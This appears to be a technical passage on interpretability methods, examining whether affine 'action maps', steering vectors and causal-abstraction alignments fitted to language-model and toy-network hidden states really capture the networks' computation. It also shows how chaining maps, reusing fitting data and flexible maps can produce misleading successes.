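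The information may also be spread over several tokens. Tang and colleagues trained probes to read the location of every object from the last token in CodeLlama-13B. Accuracy stayed below 30% for objects mentioned in the text. Probes trained only to detect whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Earlier contents of the box did not show up in earlier layers either. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once it reaches the question, rather than updating the boxes one step at a time.

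If Qwen does the same, it computes the hidden states before and after a filling separately, each from the earlier text, rather than computing the second from the first. An action map can then describe only how the two states differ. The map might still be accurate, but the model's computation would not require it to be.

In the same study, CodeLlama removes objects by a method far from a rule about states. It marks a removed object at the token that names it, and the mark makes the model less likely to mention that object in any box. When told to remove a hat from box 0 although the hat was in box 3, the model wrongly left the hat out of box 3's contents in 84% of cases. The model therefore carries out removal in a different place and a different form from the "remove" map that a researcher might look for at the last token.

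Some networks may store the actions instead of the state. In a study of objects that swap places, Li and colleagues describe an algorithm in which each layer combines neighbouring groups of swaps into one. The hidden states then hold the combined effect of the swaps in a stretch of text, and the order of the objects appears only when that stretch reaches back to the beginning. In earlier layers, an action map has no current state to update.

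A network can also have reusable updates by design. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) describes a recurrent model that turns each input token into an update and combines it with the running state by a fixed operation. Yang found no reusable update rule in Qwen, but that result covers only the places tested, and other architectures may well behave differently.

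## Chaining maps over several steps

A map that predicts one filling fairly well may still fail in a chain, because errors from earlier maps carry over into later ones. A composition test measures how much these errors affect the final result.

### What to compare a chain with

In the toy hidden states from earlier, the colour number is −2 for red, 0 for green and 2 for blue. Suppose the fitted maps are too timid and move the colour number $c$ only halfway to its target:

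$$A_{\text{red}}(c) = \frac{c}{2} - 1, \qquad A_{\text{blue}}(c) = \frac{c}{2} + 1$$

If someone fills a green cup with red and then with blue, the colour number should end at 2. The red map takes it from 0 to −1, and the blue map then takes it to 0.5, which is closer to green (0) than to blue (2). The table compares this chain with three alternatives. Errors are relative, as for single maps, so predicting no change would give an error of 1.

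| Prediction | Endpoint | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Red map, then blue map | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Blue map, then red map | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| Blue map alone | 1 | 0.50 |
| One map fitted directly to the two-step result | 2 | 0 |

The correct order scores higher than the reversed order because the last map moves the state towards its own colour. These maps would therefore get a perfect score on a test that only ranked the two orders, even though the predicted cup isn't blue.

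The chain also does no better than the last map alone, because the red map moves the state away from blue and the blue map doesn't correct for this. The direct map tests whether a single map of the same kind could have predicted the endpoint. In this example it could, so the error comes from the two maps being chained.

Some actions commute, meaning their order makes no difference. Filling a cup with red commutes with filling a jar with blue, but not with filling the same cup with blue. Researchers can apply two maps in both orders and measure the distance between the endpoints, which should be close to zero only for commuting pairs. They can also apply an action and then its inverse, such as a step right and then a step left, and check whether the state returns to its starting point. "Fill with blue" has no inverse, because a blue container could have started out any colour.

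Maps that change nothing pass the inverse test perfectly and give identical endpoints for commuting pairs (Serval, 2026, *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*). Passing these tests therefore means little unless the maps also predict the correct endpoints.

### Two fillings in Qwen3-4B

Yang chained the five container maps in all 20 ordered pairs of different actions. The results at layer 28 follow the same pattern as the toy example.

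| Prediction at layer 28 | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Both maps, correct order | 0.811 |
| Both maps, reversed order | about 0.90 |
| Last map alone | 0.685 |
| One map fitted directly to the two-step result | 0.443 |

Compared with predicting no change, the chain reduced the error by less than a fifth, while the direct map reduced it by more than half. An affine map can therefore describe much of what two fillings do to the hidden state, but the chained one-step maps describe much less of it. On average, predictions were worse with the earlier map than without it.

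With each pair and its reverse counted as one case, applying the maps in the correct order gave the lower error for all ten pairs in all three datasets. But the order hardly mattered for pairs of two colours, such as red then blue, where the correct order's advantage averaged only 0.017, compared with 0.198 for pairs that included emptying the container. When a probe read the endpoints, the advantage was 2.0 percentage points for two colours and 37.1 for pairs with emptying.

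Yang also compared pairs of actions on the same container with pairs on different containers, where the order shouldn't matter. On average, changing the order made a larger difference for the same container, as expected. But the difference was larger in only 44.6% of the matched comparisons, so a minority of comparisons with large differences must account for the average. Yang also planned an inverse test on containers but didn't run it, because the best prompts for it produced the intended behaviour only 49% of the time, below the required 80%.

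Slightly improving the one-step maps did little to reduce the error from chaining them. Adding the validation container to the fitting data lowered the one-step error from 0.519 to 0.474, but the chained error fell only from 0.811 to 0.798.

Chaining also failed at the early layers, where one-step maps had worked well. At layer 4 the error rose from 0.299 for one action to 0.542 for two, and at layer 16 it rose from 0.347 to 0.726. No dataset passed the full composition test at either layer. On sentence templates not used for fitting, the two-step errors exceeded 1.33, which is worse than predicting no change. This is consistent with the suspicion that the early maps partly describe the wording of the text, although maps fitted on so few templates might fail on new ones for other reasons.

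### Right order, wrong endpoint

The composition test can succeed when suitable maps exist. On the artificial permutation states described earlier, Yang's two-step error was about 0.00000005. The error on the inverse test was equally small, and the distance between the results of applying two maps in either order perfectly separated commuting from non-commuting pairs.

In the six transformers that learned the same permutation task, however, the one-step maps had failed, and the average two-step error was 1.07 for the medium networks and 1.02 for the large ones. Always predicting the average hidden state would give an error of about 1. The hidden states did have the same overall arrangement after zero, one or two swaps, apart from a rotation, and the maps could distinguish the correct order of swaps from the reverse.

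Yang also analyzed why the chains failed in these networks. Chained maps had an error of 0.835 on held-out starting orders. When Yang gave the later map the network's real intermediate state instead of a predicted one, the error fell to 0.540. Maps fitted specifically to states that had already undergone one swap had an error of 0.497. Much of the error therefore came from feeding one prediction into the next, but the maps still had substantial error without that step.

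The grid world shows most clearly why ranking pairs is not enough. The grid wraps at its edges, and its ten moves include shifts, a swap of the two coordinates, and shears, which slide each row by an amount that depends on its height. Of the 45 pairs of moves, 21 commute. In all nine trained networks, the maps separated commuting from non-commuting pairs with an AUROC of 1.000, but they failed every test of whether they reached the right state.

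Maps that move points only half as far as they should can still show correctly whether the order of two steps matters, even though their endpoints are wrong. Starting from (0, 0), a step right and a step up lead to (0.5, 0.5) in either order, when they should lead to (1, 1). Order does matter for a step up and a shear that should move a point right by its height. At half strength, stepping up and then shearing leads to (0.25, 0.5) instead of (1, 1), while shearing and then stepping up leads to (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 1).

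The medium and large grid networks were more than 99% accurate on sequences of familiar length but only 6.5% to 7.3% accurate on longer ones, so they had not learned a general solution to the task. Yang therefore doesn't use them to judge whether a competent network has reusable maps.

### Fitting maps on states that have already changed

Part of the trouble may be that later in a chain, a map is applied to unfamiliar states. Serval studied this with image encoders, networks that turn pictures into vectors. One map predicted the effect of enlarging an object about the image centre, and another predicted the effect of shifting it. The experiment then used the maps to predict how the result of enlarging first would differ from that of shifting first.

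The table shows scores for one encoder, DINOv2, on photographs that stayed in view. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is as good as predicting no difference, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Chained maps, fitted on unchanged pictures | −0.429 |
| Average difference in the training data, whatever the picture | 0.357 |
| Chained maps, fitted on a mixture of unchanged and changed pictures | 0.649 |
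| Direct map to the difference | 0.826 |

The mixture contained no more examples per map, so the improvement came from the kind of example. In Yang's permutation networks, maps fitted to states one swap deep also did better, which supports the same conclusion. But mixing barely helped when parts of the photograph moved in and out of view.

The direct map beat chains of maps fitted on unchanged pictures in all 24 comparisons across four encoders. Serval notes that a direct affine map should in principle do at least as well, because the difference between two affine chains is an affine function of the starting state. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its direction.

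Serval also tested two networks trained to predict what a camera will see after a robot pushes a block. When shown the final image, one network identified which of two orders the pushes had come in 97% of the time, even when both orders left the block in the same place. It could use other traces, such as the pusher's position. When the goal concerned only the block's final position and angle, giving either network the true image after the first push reduced the penalty from its wrong choices by about a quarter. As with the order signal on the container task, recognising the sequence was much easier than predicting its result.

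### Sequences kept out of training

The tests so far fit maps to an already trained network. Researchers can also train a network on some sequences of actions and check whether it handles the others. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect a reusable rule inside it.

Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, studied models that do their intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of text, a method called latent chain-of-thought. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to update a state according to a fixed rule for each symbol in a short sequence. In each version of the experiment, they trained the model on eight of the nine possible two-symbol sequences and tested it on the ninth.

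The model needed 80% accuracy to pass on a sequence. It always passed on the eight familiar sequences and always failed on the held-out one, though it had partial success on some held-out sequences. But when Ding and colleagues removed whole groups of related sequences from training, such as those with the same net effect, performance on the removed groups collapsed. They conclude that the model had been interpolating from similar sequences rather than applying the rule one symbol at a time.

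This is good evidence that the model did not learn a general rule. It is weaker evidence about whether such models can learn one, because eight sequences are very few to learn from.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that a state may be spread across several positions. In a smaller model that solved arithmetic problems, Ding and colleagues replaced the current hidden state along with the stored information that attention reads from earlier reasoning steps. The model gave the intended answer 20.3% of the time when they replaced the stored information for only the last step, and at least 98.4% of the time when they replaced it for three or more steps. A map fitted to a single position could therefore miss much of what such a model uses.

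The recurrent model in *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* did much better on unseen combinations. Its training sequences had eight symbols and never included two particular pairs of neighbouring symbols, while every test sequence included both pairs. The model gave the correct final state in all 250 test sequences at each length tested, up to 1,048,576 symbols.

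The model has a built-in operation for combining updates, and it rounds the final result to the nearest of the 36 valid states. Accuracy collapsed when the experimenters softened the rounding, so the experiment shows what a network can do with the right structure built in. The ordinary networks used for comparison stayed near chance, but each had only 200 training sequences, so their failure is weaker evidence about what they could learn.

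### Chains judged by the model's behaviour

The strongest evidence for chained operations in ordinary language models comes from *Latent Assembly* by Chen and colleagues. They put a predicted hidden state into the model, let the remaining layers run, and checked whether the model gave the right answer. They did not require the prediction to match the model's whole hidden state.

A read map extracts a short description $z$, called a program state, from the hidden states at a chosen layer and set of positions. An operation $O$ turns one program state into another. A write map puts a program state into another run without changing unrelated information. In the toy example, a read map could extract the colour number, an operation could change it to blue, and a write map could put it back without changing the container.

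Chen and colleagues' main example is looking up a fact in a table of people. SELECT picks a person, such as the first in the table, and LOAD retrieves one fact about that person, such as their city. To find out what SELECT passes on, they took the intermediate state from a run with a question about Alice's job and put it into a run with its own table and a question about Bob's city.

The answer was "Lima", Alice's city in the recipient's table, so the state had carried a reference to Alice rather than her job or the request for a job. This happened in every test on Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and in 83% of tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

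In their composition test, LOAD must start from the reference that the fitted SELECT operation predicts:

$$\hat z_1 = O_{\text{SELECT}}(z_0), \qquad \hat z_2 = O_{\text{LOAD}}(\hat z_1)$$

The experimenters can't replace $\hat z_1$ with the model's own intermediate state, so any error in SELECT carries over into LOAD. For numerical facts in Qwen, this test gave the normalised score of 0.82 mentioned earlier:

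$$\frac{0.990 - 0.945}{1.000 - 0.945} = \frac{0.045}{0.055} \approx 0.82$$

The high baseline left little room to improve, but other versions of the test had more.

| Model and facts | Baseline | Chain | Reference | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, numbers | 94.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Qwen, text | 67.5% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.74 |
| Gemma, text | 17.5% | 89.0% | 100% | 0.87 |
| Llama, text | 0% | 59.8% | 95.1% | 0.63 |

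The Gemma result is the most convincing of the four, because the chain raised success from 17.5% to 89.0%.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on transformers built directly from known programs, where they could check every intermediate state. Each program applied rotations and reflections to a square, which has eight possible orientations. The researchers fitted operations on networks that applied only one symmetry, then chained them in ten new pairs, starting from each of the eight orientations. The intermediate state, final state and output were correct in all 80 cases. Reversing the order worked for the four pairs that commute and failed for the six that don't.

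This is a much stronger test of order than a ranking, because the endpoints were also correct. But these networks were built to store their states neatly, and a trained language model may not store its states that way.

### Linking operations from different tasks

A longer chain combined LOAD from a fact-lookup task, ADD from an arithmetic task and COMPARE from a quantity-comparison task. Copying the raw hidden state from one operation to the next never worked, because each operation used a different internal format.

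Chen and colleagues therefore fitted two converters. One translates an operation's result into a common format, and the other inserts that result into the input of the next operation. They fitted each converter on its own source task and did not adjust it for the new task.

The new task was to retrieve a sensor's reading, apply a correction, and decide whether the result was above, below or equal to a threshold. The table shows Qwen's accuracy on 150 questions.

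| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering immediately | 33% |
| Linked chain of three operations | 81% |
| Reference, with the correct state supplied to COMPARE | 90% |
| Written reasoning | 100% |

The chain was right on all 100 questions where the result was above or below the threshold, but on only 42% of the 50 where the two were equal. The reference was right on only 70% of those 50. Gemma's overall accuracy was also 81%, slightly above its own reference of 80%.

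To check that the chain used its inputs, the experimenters made LOAD retrieve a different sensor, and Qwen's answer matched the new sensor in 99% of cases. They also collected 143 questions for which the altered program, the original reading and a chain that skipped the correction would give different answers. Qwen's answer matched the altered program in all 143, which is strong evidence that both the retrieved reading and the addition affected the result.

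They then lengthened the chain by adding more corrections before the comparison. The table leaves out questions where the result equals the threshold.

| Number of operations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.967 |
| 6 | 0.927 |
| 10 | 0.847 |

Errors in the numbers build up faster than these figures show. Given an exact input, each step returned the exact value 86% to 94% of the time. If errors were independent and never cancelled out, eight additions in a row would give the exact value about 30% to 61% of the time. The comparison can still be correct when the value is not exact, because a result well above the threshold stays above it after a small error. A chain that wrote out each intermediate result in text stayed at least 99.3% accurate.

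### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Yang tests whether a chain predicts the hidden state that the network would reach, while Chen and colleagues test whether the state they install leads to the right answer. In the toy example, a chain that ends at 1.2 instead of 2 has an error of 0.4, but if the model outputs the nearest colour, its answer is still "blue". A chain can therefore lead to the right answer even when it ends far from the state the network would reach.

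The behavioural test also covers less of the hidden state. Yang's maps must predict all 2,560 numbers. Chen and colleagues change only a small subspace and keep the rest of the recipient's state, so the chain can't introduce errors there. Their swaps inside and outside the subspace, described earlier, are good evidence that the models normally use it, but don't show that a chain recreates the full state.

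The fitted parts also do different jobs. A container map has to do the filling itself, while the converters in the sensor task move values between operations and the model's own layers do the adding and comparing. The experimenters also run each operation separately and put its inputs in place. In one test, Qwen could write the correct program for all 400 questions, but an outside program had to execute it. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the model runs the whole chain internally in one pass.

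Serval fitted maps for "one day later" and "two days later" in SmolLM3-3B. On prompts that asked for a day of the week, chaining the two maps from layer 28 onwards produced the day three days later in 63% to 67% of cases. A map fitted directly to a three-day shift did about as well. The unedited model answered 73.8% of its questions correctly.

The same study also compared chained predictions with the model's own hidden states on other prompts, which only mentioned a day. At layer 30, the squared error was 0.59 of the squared distance the state should have moved. The square root is about 0.77, close to the error of 0.811 on the container task. The two experiments used different prompts, so their results are not directly comparable, but they show how a model can look successful on one measure and unsuccessful on the other.

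Something simpler than a general rule for adding days may also explain the successful edits. On the prompts used for fitting, moving the state between the average states for the seven possible answers worked nearly as well as the maps. On questions that required two shifts in a row and had no context sentence before them, editing with the one-shift maps lowered accuracy from 32% to 13–23%. Serval concludes that the maps partly summarise what affects the answer but are not the model's own mechanism.

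## How scores on the fitting data mislead

A map can score well without capturing how the network changes its hidden states if the test shares too much with the data behind the map. Suppose a researcher fits a "fill with blue" map on two containers. In the toy hidden states, the colour number should end at 2 for every container, but real measurements vary a little. Say it ends at 2.3 for a green cup, whose container number is 3, and at 1.7 for a green jar, whose container number is 5. A map that predicts the final colour number $c'$ from the container number $k$ can match both cases exactly:

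$$c' = 3.2 - 0.3k$$

For a new container with number 9, this map predicts 0.5, which is closer to green than to blue. The correct rule, $c' = 2$, is off by 0.3 on both fitting cases. The wrong map therefore has a lower error than the correct rule on the fitting data, and its mistake shows up only on a new container.

### Familiar and new starting states

Yang measured this effect in the transformers that learned to track the order of five objects. In one analysis, the average one-step error was 0.260 for starting orders in the fitting data and 0.786 for other orders. The pass mark was 0.50, so a researcher who tested only starting orders in the fitting data would have reported success. More flexible maps, including small nonlinear networks, did not consistently fix the problem.

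Scores can still mislead when the test texts are kept out of the fitting data. On the container task, Yang also fitted maps to the test containers, F and G, using cross-fitting. This method divides the texts about F and G into five parts, fits the maps on four parts, tests them on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. No map was tested on texts used to fit it, yet the mean error at layer 28 was 0.398, compared with 0.519 for the maps fitted on containers A to D. All 15 combinations of action and dataset passed with the cross-fitted maps, compared with four for the maps fitted on A to D.

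The cross-fitted maps did better than the main maps despite having fewer pairs per action, about 160 compared with 500. Their fitting data included other texts about the same containers. The error of 0.398 is a fair estimate for new texts about containers in the fitting data, but it is not evidence that the maps work on new containers.

The gap between the two scores also depends on which containers the researcher holds out. In a follow-up, Yang rotated the containers through the training and test sets in seven splits and gave both methods the same number of examples. The average error was 0.424 when maps were fitted and tested on the same container and 0.473 when they were tested on new containers. This gap of 0.05 is less than half the original 0.12, so F and G may have been an unusually hard pair. An average error of 0.473 is also low enough to pass, so a different choice of test containers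 might have changed the verdict.

### Refitting with the validation data

Yang originally used container E only to choose settings for the maps. After choosing settings, researchers often add the validation data to the training data and fit the final map on both. This is legitimate because it doesn't use the test data.

Yang combined this with a second change, which gave more weight to pairs whose hidden states moved only a short distance, where small errors can produce a large relative error. With both changes, the maps passed in all 15 cases. The weighting at first seemed to be the reason. Yang then tested the changes separately.

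| Containers in the fitting data | Weighting | One-step error | Cases passed | Two-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | No | 0.519 | 4 of 15 | 0.811 |
| A to D | Yes | 0.511 | 5 of 15 | – |
| A to E | No | 0.474 | 14 of 15 | 0.798 |
| A to E | Yes | 0.469 | 15 of 15 | 0.787 |

Most of the improvement came from adding container E. The original test measured how well maps fitted on four containers and 500 pairs per action predict two new containers. The refit measured the same for maps fitted on five containers and 600 pairs. Both results are valid, and the second suggests that more variety in the fitting data helps.

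But Yang ran the refit after the original maps had failed. A researcher who tries several reasonable procedures and reports whichever passes will report too many successes. Yang therefore kept the original verdict and called the refit exploratory.

The refit also failed the composition test in all three datasets. One requirement was that the relative distance between the predictions of the chained maps and those of a direct two-step map be below 0.50. With the unweighted refit, it rose from 0.794 to 0.820. A researcher who reported only the one-step results would have missed this failure.

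### Reused requests and chosen layers

Steering vectors have fewer adjustable parameters than action maps, but their tests can also reuse the fitting data. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* discloses several such cases and measures most of them.

An early test built each tool's vector from a single request and then steered that same request. If $h_a$ is the hidden state for the weather request and $h_b$ is the one for the email request, steering at full strength adds the whole difference between them and gives

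$$h_a + (h_b - h_a) = h_b$$

This is an ordinary patch of the whole hidden state, so it doesn't test whether the vector works on any other request.

Some of the main results on real APIs have a milder form of this problem. In the airline and retail tests, the researchers tested steering on the same requests they had used to build the vectors, and in a third test they used near-copies of those requests. They later tested eight models on five new wordings for each tool. The success rate fell by 3 percentage points on average and by at most 6, although results for individual tool lists changed by up to about 15 points. In another check, at a middle layer, Gemma 3 4B had a success rate of 52.0% on reused requests and 51.4% on held-out ones, while Qwen 3 4B had rates of 74.0% and 73.8%. Reuse hardly inflated these scores, perhaps because averaging two requests allows little memorising.

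The choice of test request mattered more. The main test with 15 tools held out one fixed request per tool, and holding out a different one changed the success rate by up to 19 points. The test's 210 pairs of tools share only 15 requests and 15 target tools, so the results are not independent. Gemma 3 4B's success rate of 56% has a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 63% if each pair is treated as independent. When the researchers accounted for the shared targets, the intervals widened to about 20 points on either side.

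Choosing the best layer on the test data can also inflate a result. Suppose steering has a true success rate of 50% at each of eight layers, and a researcher tests 210 independent pairs per layer. Chance gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the errors at different layers are independent, the highest of the eight measured rates will average about 55%.

The tool-vector researchers used the evaluated requests to choose the middle layer where steering had the largest advantage over directly raising the score of the tool's name. They then held out a different request and tested the same layer again. Steering still had the advantage, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. They did not repeat the choice of layer on new requests, so it is less certain exactly where the advantage peaks.

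In one case, how the vectors were built affected the score. The researchers used the vectors to predict which tool calls would be wrong, expecting more errors when a request was almost equally close to two tools. On the BFCL benchmark, this signal had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 in three models. But some tools had no spare example requests, so the researchers had built those tools' vectors from their descriptions. Nearly all the errors occurred on tool lists where at least two tools had example requests. Knowing only whether a list was of this kind gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, without using the model. Within those lists, the signal's AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.63.

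### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Even a good score on held-out data can mislead if the map is flexible enough. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The algorithm has intermediate variables, such as the current colour of a container. If the network implements the algorithm, changing one of these variables should affect the output in the same way as changing the matching part of the network.

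The usual test takes two inputs, called the base and the source. Suppose the base text describes a green container and the source text a blue one. If we run the algorithm on the base text but give its colour variable the value from the source text, it outputs "blue". The network should also output "blue" when we run it on the base text but replace the corresponding part of its hidden state with that part from the source run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

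Researchers don't know in advance which part of the hidden state matches the variable. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the dispute over dormant pathways, looks for it by training an alignment map $\varphi$. This is a reversible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to the variable, replaces their values in the base with those from the source, and converts the result back:

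$$h_{\text{new}} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{base coordinates with the variable's values from the source}\big)$$

Training adjusts $\varphi$ so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. If $\varphi$ can only rotate the space, this is the subspace swap described earlier, but a nonlinear $\varphi$ is much more flexible.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that an unrestricted $\varphi$ can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that different inputs produce different hidden states. For each possible output, every layer must have a hidden state that leads to it, and the network must have enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

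Roughly, the proof works because each hidden state identifies its input, so a complex enough $\varphi$ can act as a lookup table. It can identify the two inputs and return a hidden state that makes the network output the answer the algorithm would give. The algorithm's computation then happens in $\varphi$, and the network only turns the chosen hidden state into an output.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, or that the map will work on new inputs. In one experiment, the researchers tried to align a small network with an algorithm that it probably did not use. Accuracy on the training data was above 99% with 1,000 examples, but at most 55% with 1.28 million. The map could apparently memorise a small dataset but not a large one.

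Other maps did work on held-out data, even in networks that could not do the task. One example used the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues used with GPT-2 Small, with an algorithm whose variable records the order in which the names appear. In Pythia language models with random weights, nonlinear maps reached almost perfect accuracy on held-out sentences.

However, the training and test sentences shared names. When the researchers used different names in the two sets, they found no map that worked for the random version of Pythia-410M. For the trained version, a nonlinear map still worked perfectly and a linear one worked fairly well. Splitting by name therefore revealed a false success that splitting by sentence had missed. This is a good reason to hold out whole containers rather than individual texts.

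Flexible maps can mislead even when they are tested on new inputs. The same researchers trained a small network to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where each letter records whether two vectors are equal. The formula "b and (a or c)" always gives the same answer but uses different intermediate values. At the second layer, linear maps matched the first algorithm almost perfectly and the second about 75% of the time. With nonlinear maps, both scores were close to perfect on new inputs, so they did not show which algorithm the researchers had trained the network to use.

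### Why linear maps can also mislead

The theorem does not apply to maps limited to linear functions, but such maps could miss signals that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable first choice for language models.

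They can still produce false successes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, describes a model that chooses between "is" and "are". The choice should depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, not on whether it is a man or a woman.

Suppose the first number in the hidden state is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and no later layer uses it. The second number is −1 when the verb should be "is" and 1 when it should be "are". A sentence about one man has the state (−2, −1), and a sentence about one woman has (2, −1). If we replace the man's component along the diagonal direction $(1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2})$ with the woman's, we add 2 to both of his numbers and get (0, 1), so the model writes "are".

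The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model always writes "is" for one man or one woman. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It joins one direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that controls the output. The model normally uses the second direction, unlike the dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues found.

Sutter and colleagues used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations and found parasite features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In the example, replacing "man" with "woman" in the sentence would expose the false feature, because the verb stays the same. Testing on new nouns might not expose it, because the gender direction could distinguish those too.

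### Signals that contain the answer

Some methods give a model information about the answer even at test time. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained models to discover actions from videos without action labels. One network compares the current frame with the next and produces a list of numbers called a latent action. A second network uses the latent action and the past frames to predict the next one:

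$$z_t = g(s_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = p(s_0, \dots, s_t, z_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the encoded frame at time $t$ and $z_t$ is the latent action. Since $g$ receives the next frame, $z_t$ could encode that frame instead of describing a movement. The prediction would then be excellent on any video, including held-out ones. An action map avoids this problem because it receives only the earlier hidden state and the name of the action.

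Garrido and colleagues first tested for copying by joining unrelated videos to create abrupt scene changes. A model could predict the new scene from a latent action that copied the next frame, but not from one that described a small movement. Prediction error rose by a factor of 2.0 to 2.5 at the cut in all six models tested, so the latent actions did not copy the whole frame.

Some information may still have leaked. In the models with sparse latent actions, the error after a cut was 0.66 when the latent action could carry little information and 0.50 when it could carry more. The reconstructed scenes were also slightly more recognisable when it could carry more, though still very poor.

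The second test moves an action from one video to another and back. Garrido and colleagues infer a latent action, such as a man walking left, from video A and apply it to video B, which shows a flying ball. If the action transfers, the ball moves left. They then infer the action again from the predicted version of video B and apply it to video A. The error in predicting video A should be only slightly higher with this re-inferred action than with the original one.

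It rose by a factor of 1.03 to 1.34 across models and two video collections. This test alone does not rule out copying. If the latent action contained the whole next frame of video A, applying it to video B would produce that frame, and inferring the action again would recover it perfectly. The scene-cut test makes copying unlikely.

A latent action that carries almost no information could also pass both tests, because it could not reproduce a new scene and moving it between videos would change little. The smallest increase in error, a factor of 1.03, came from models whose predictions were already poor. On videos of human activities, the error of one such model rose from 0.32 to 0.33, while that of a model with richer latent actions rose from 0.20 to 0.26. The second model transferred its actions less consistently but still predicted the video better. Researchers should therefore report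 the error itself as well as the increase.

### Low errors before the states have separated

The untrained grid-world network described earlier had a low map error only because its hidden states were almost identical. Suppose all the states lie within 0.1 of their average and Yang divides the errors by a fixed value of 1. Always predicting the average then gives an error of at most 0.1.

The two-step error was also misleadingly low before training, at 0.120, compared with 0.920 afterwards. The untrained network could not do the task, but a researcher who compared only these errors might conclude that training had destroyed a good set of action maps. Yang had planned to test whether networks with more accurate maps also behaved more coherently, but found no clear relationship across 99 training checkpoints. The test could not be interpreted, partly because it included early checkpoints with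 nearly identical states.

### Safeguards and what they prevent

No single safeguard covers all these cases.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole containers, names or states | Success that depends on familiar cases | The test may share sentence templates with the fitting data |
| Set the pass mark and analysis in advance | Choosing a standard that fits the result | The pass mark may be arbitrary |
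| Select on one dataset and confirm on another | Mistaking a lucky choice of layer or candidate for a real effect | Both datasets may cover the same narrow task |
| Correct for the number of tests | False positives from trying many candidates | Real but weak effects may fail |
| Limit the map's complexity or the information in a signal | A map that computes the answer, or a signal that contains it | Linear maps can join unrelated directions |
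| Check that the network can do the task and its states differ | Low errors from nearly identical states | The network may solve the task without the proposed rule |

Shan combined several of these in the experiment that moved an operation between numbers and letters. Shan used the first dataset, called construction, to choose the layers and identify promising candidates, and had no access to the second, called confirmation, until those choices were fixed. Five of the 36 candidates passed construction, but only one of them also passed confirmation. Two no longer qualified for the confirmation test because the model did not perform the operations reliably enough, and the other two failed it.

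Testing 36 candidates at the usual 5% level would produce 1.8 false positives on average if none had a real effect. Shan used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35, and so on. Candidates that did not qualify for testing still counted towards the 36, so the correction did not weaken when many dropped out.

Of the six candidates that reached the confirmation test, five had p-values below 0.05 before correction and three after. One of the two that rose above 0.05 was the reverse of the successful edit, from "previous" to "next", with the same wording and domains. The correction raised its p-value from 0.003 to 0.097. This is only weak evidence that the reverse edit has no effect, because the correction also makes real effects harder to detect.

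Each candidate also had to pass 12 comparisons, covering four measures of the effect in each direction between the domains and in both directions together. Shan used the largest of the 12 p-values, so a strong result in one direction could not hide a weak one in the other.

Shan later repeated the test of the successful candidate with different software and obtained the same 12 estimates. This makes a coding error less likely but adds no independent data. Construction and confirmation both used the same 16 numbers and letters in the same model. The confirmation is good evidence that the result didn't come from selecting a lucky candidate, but it doesn't show that the edit would work with other symbols.
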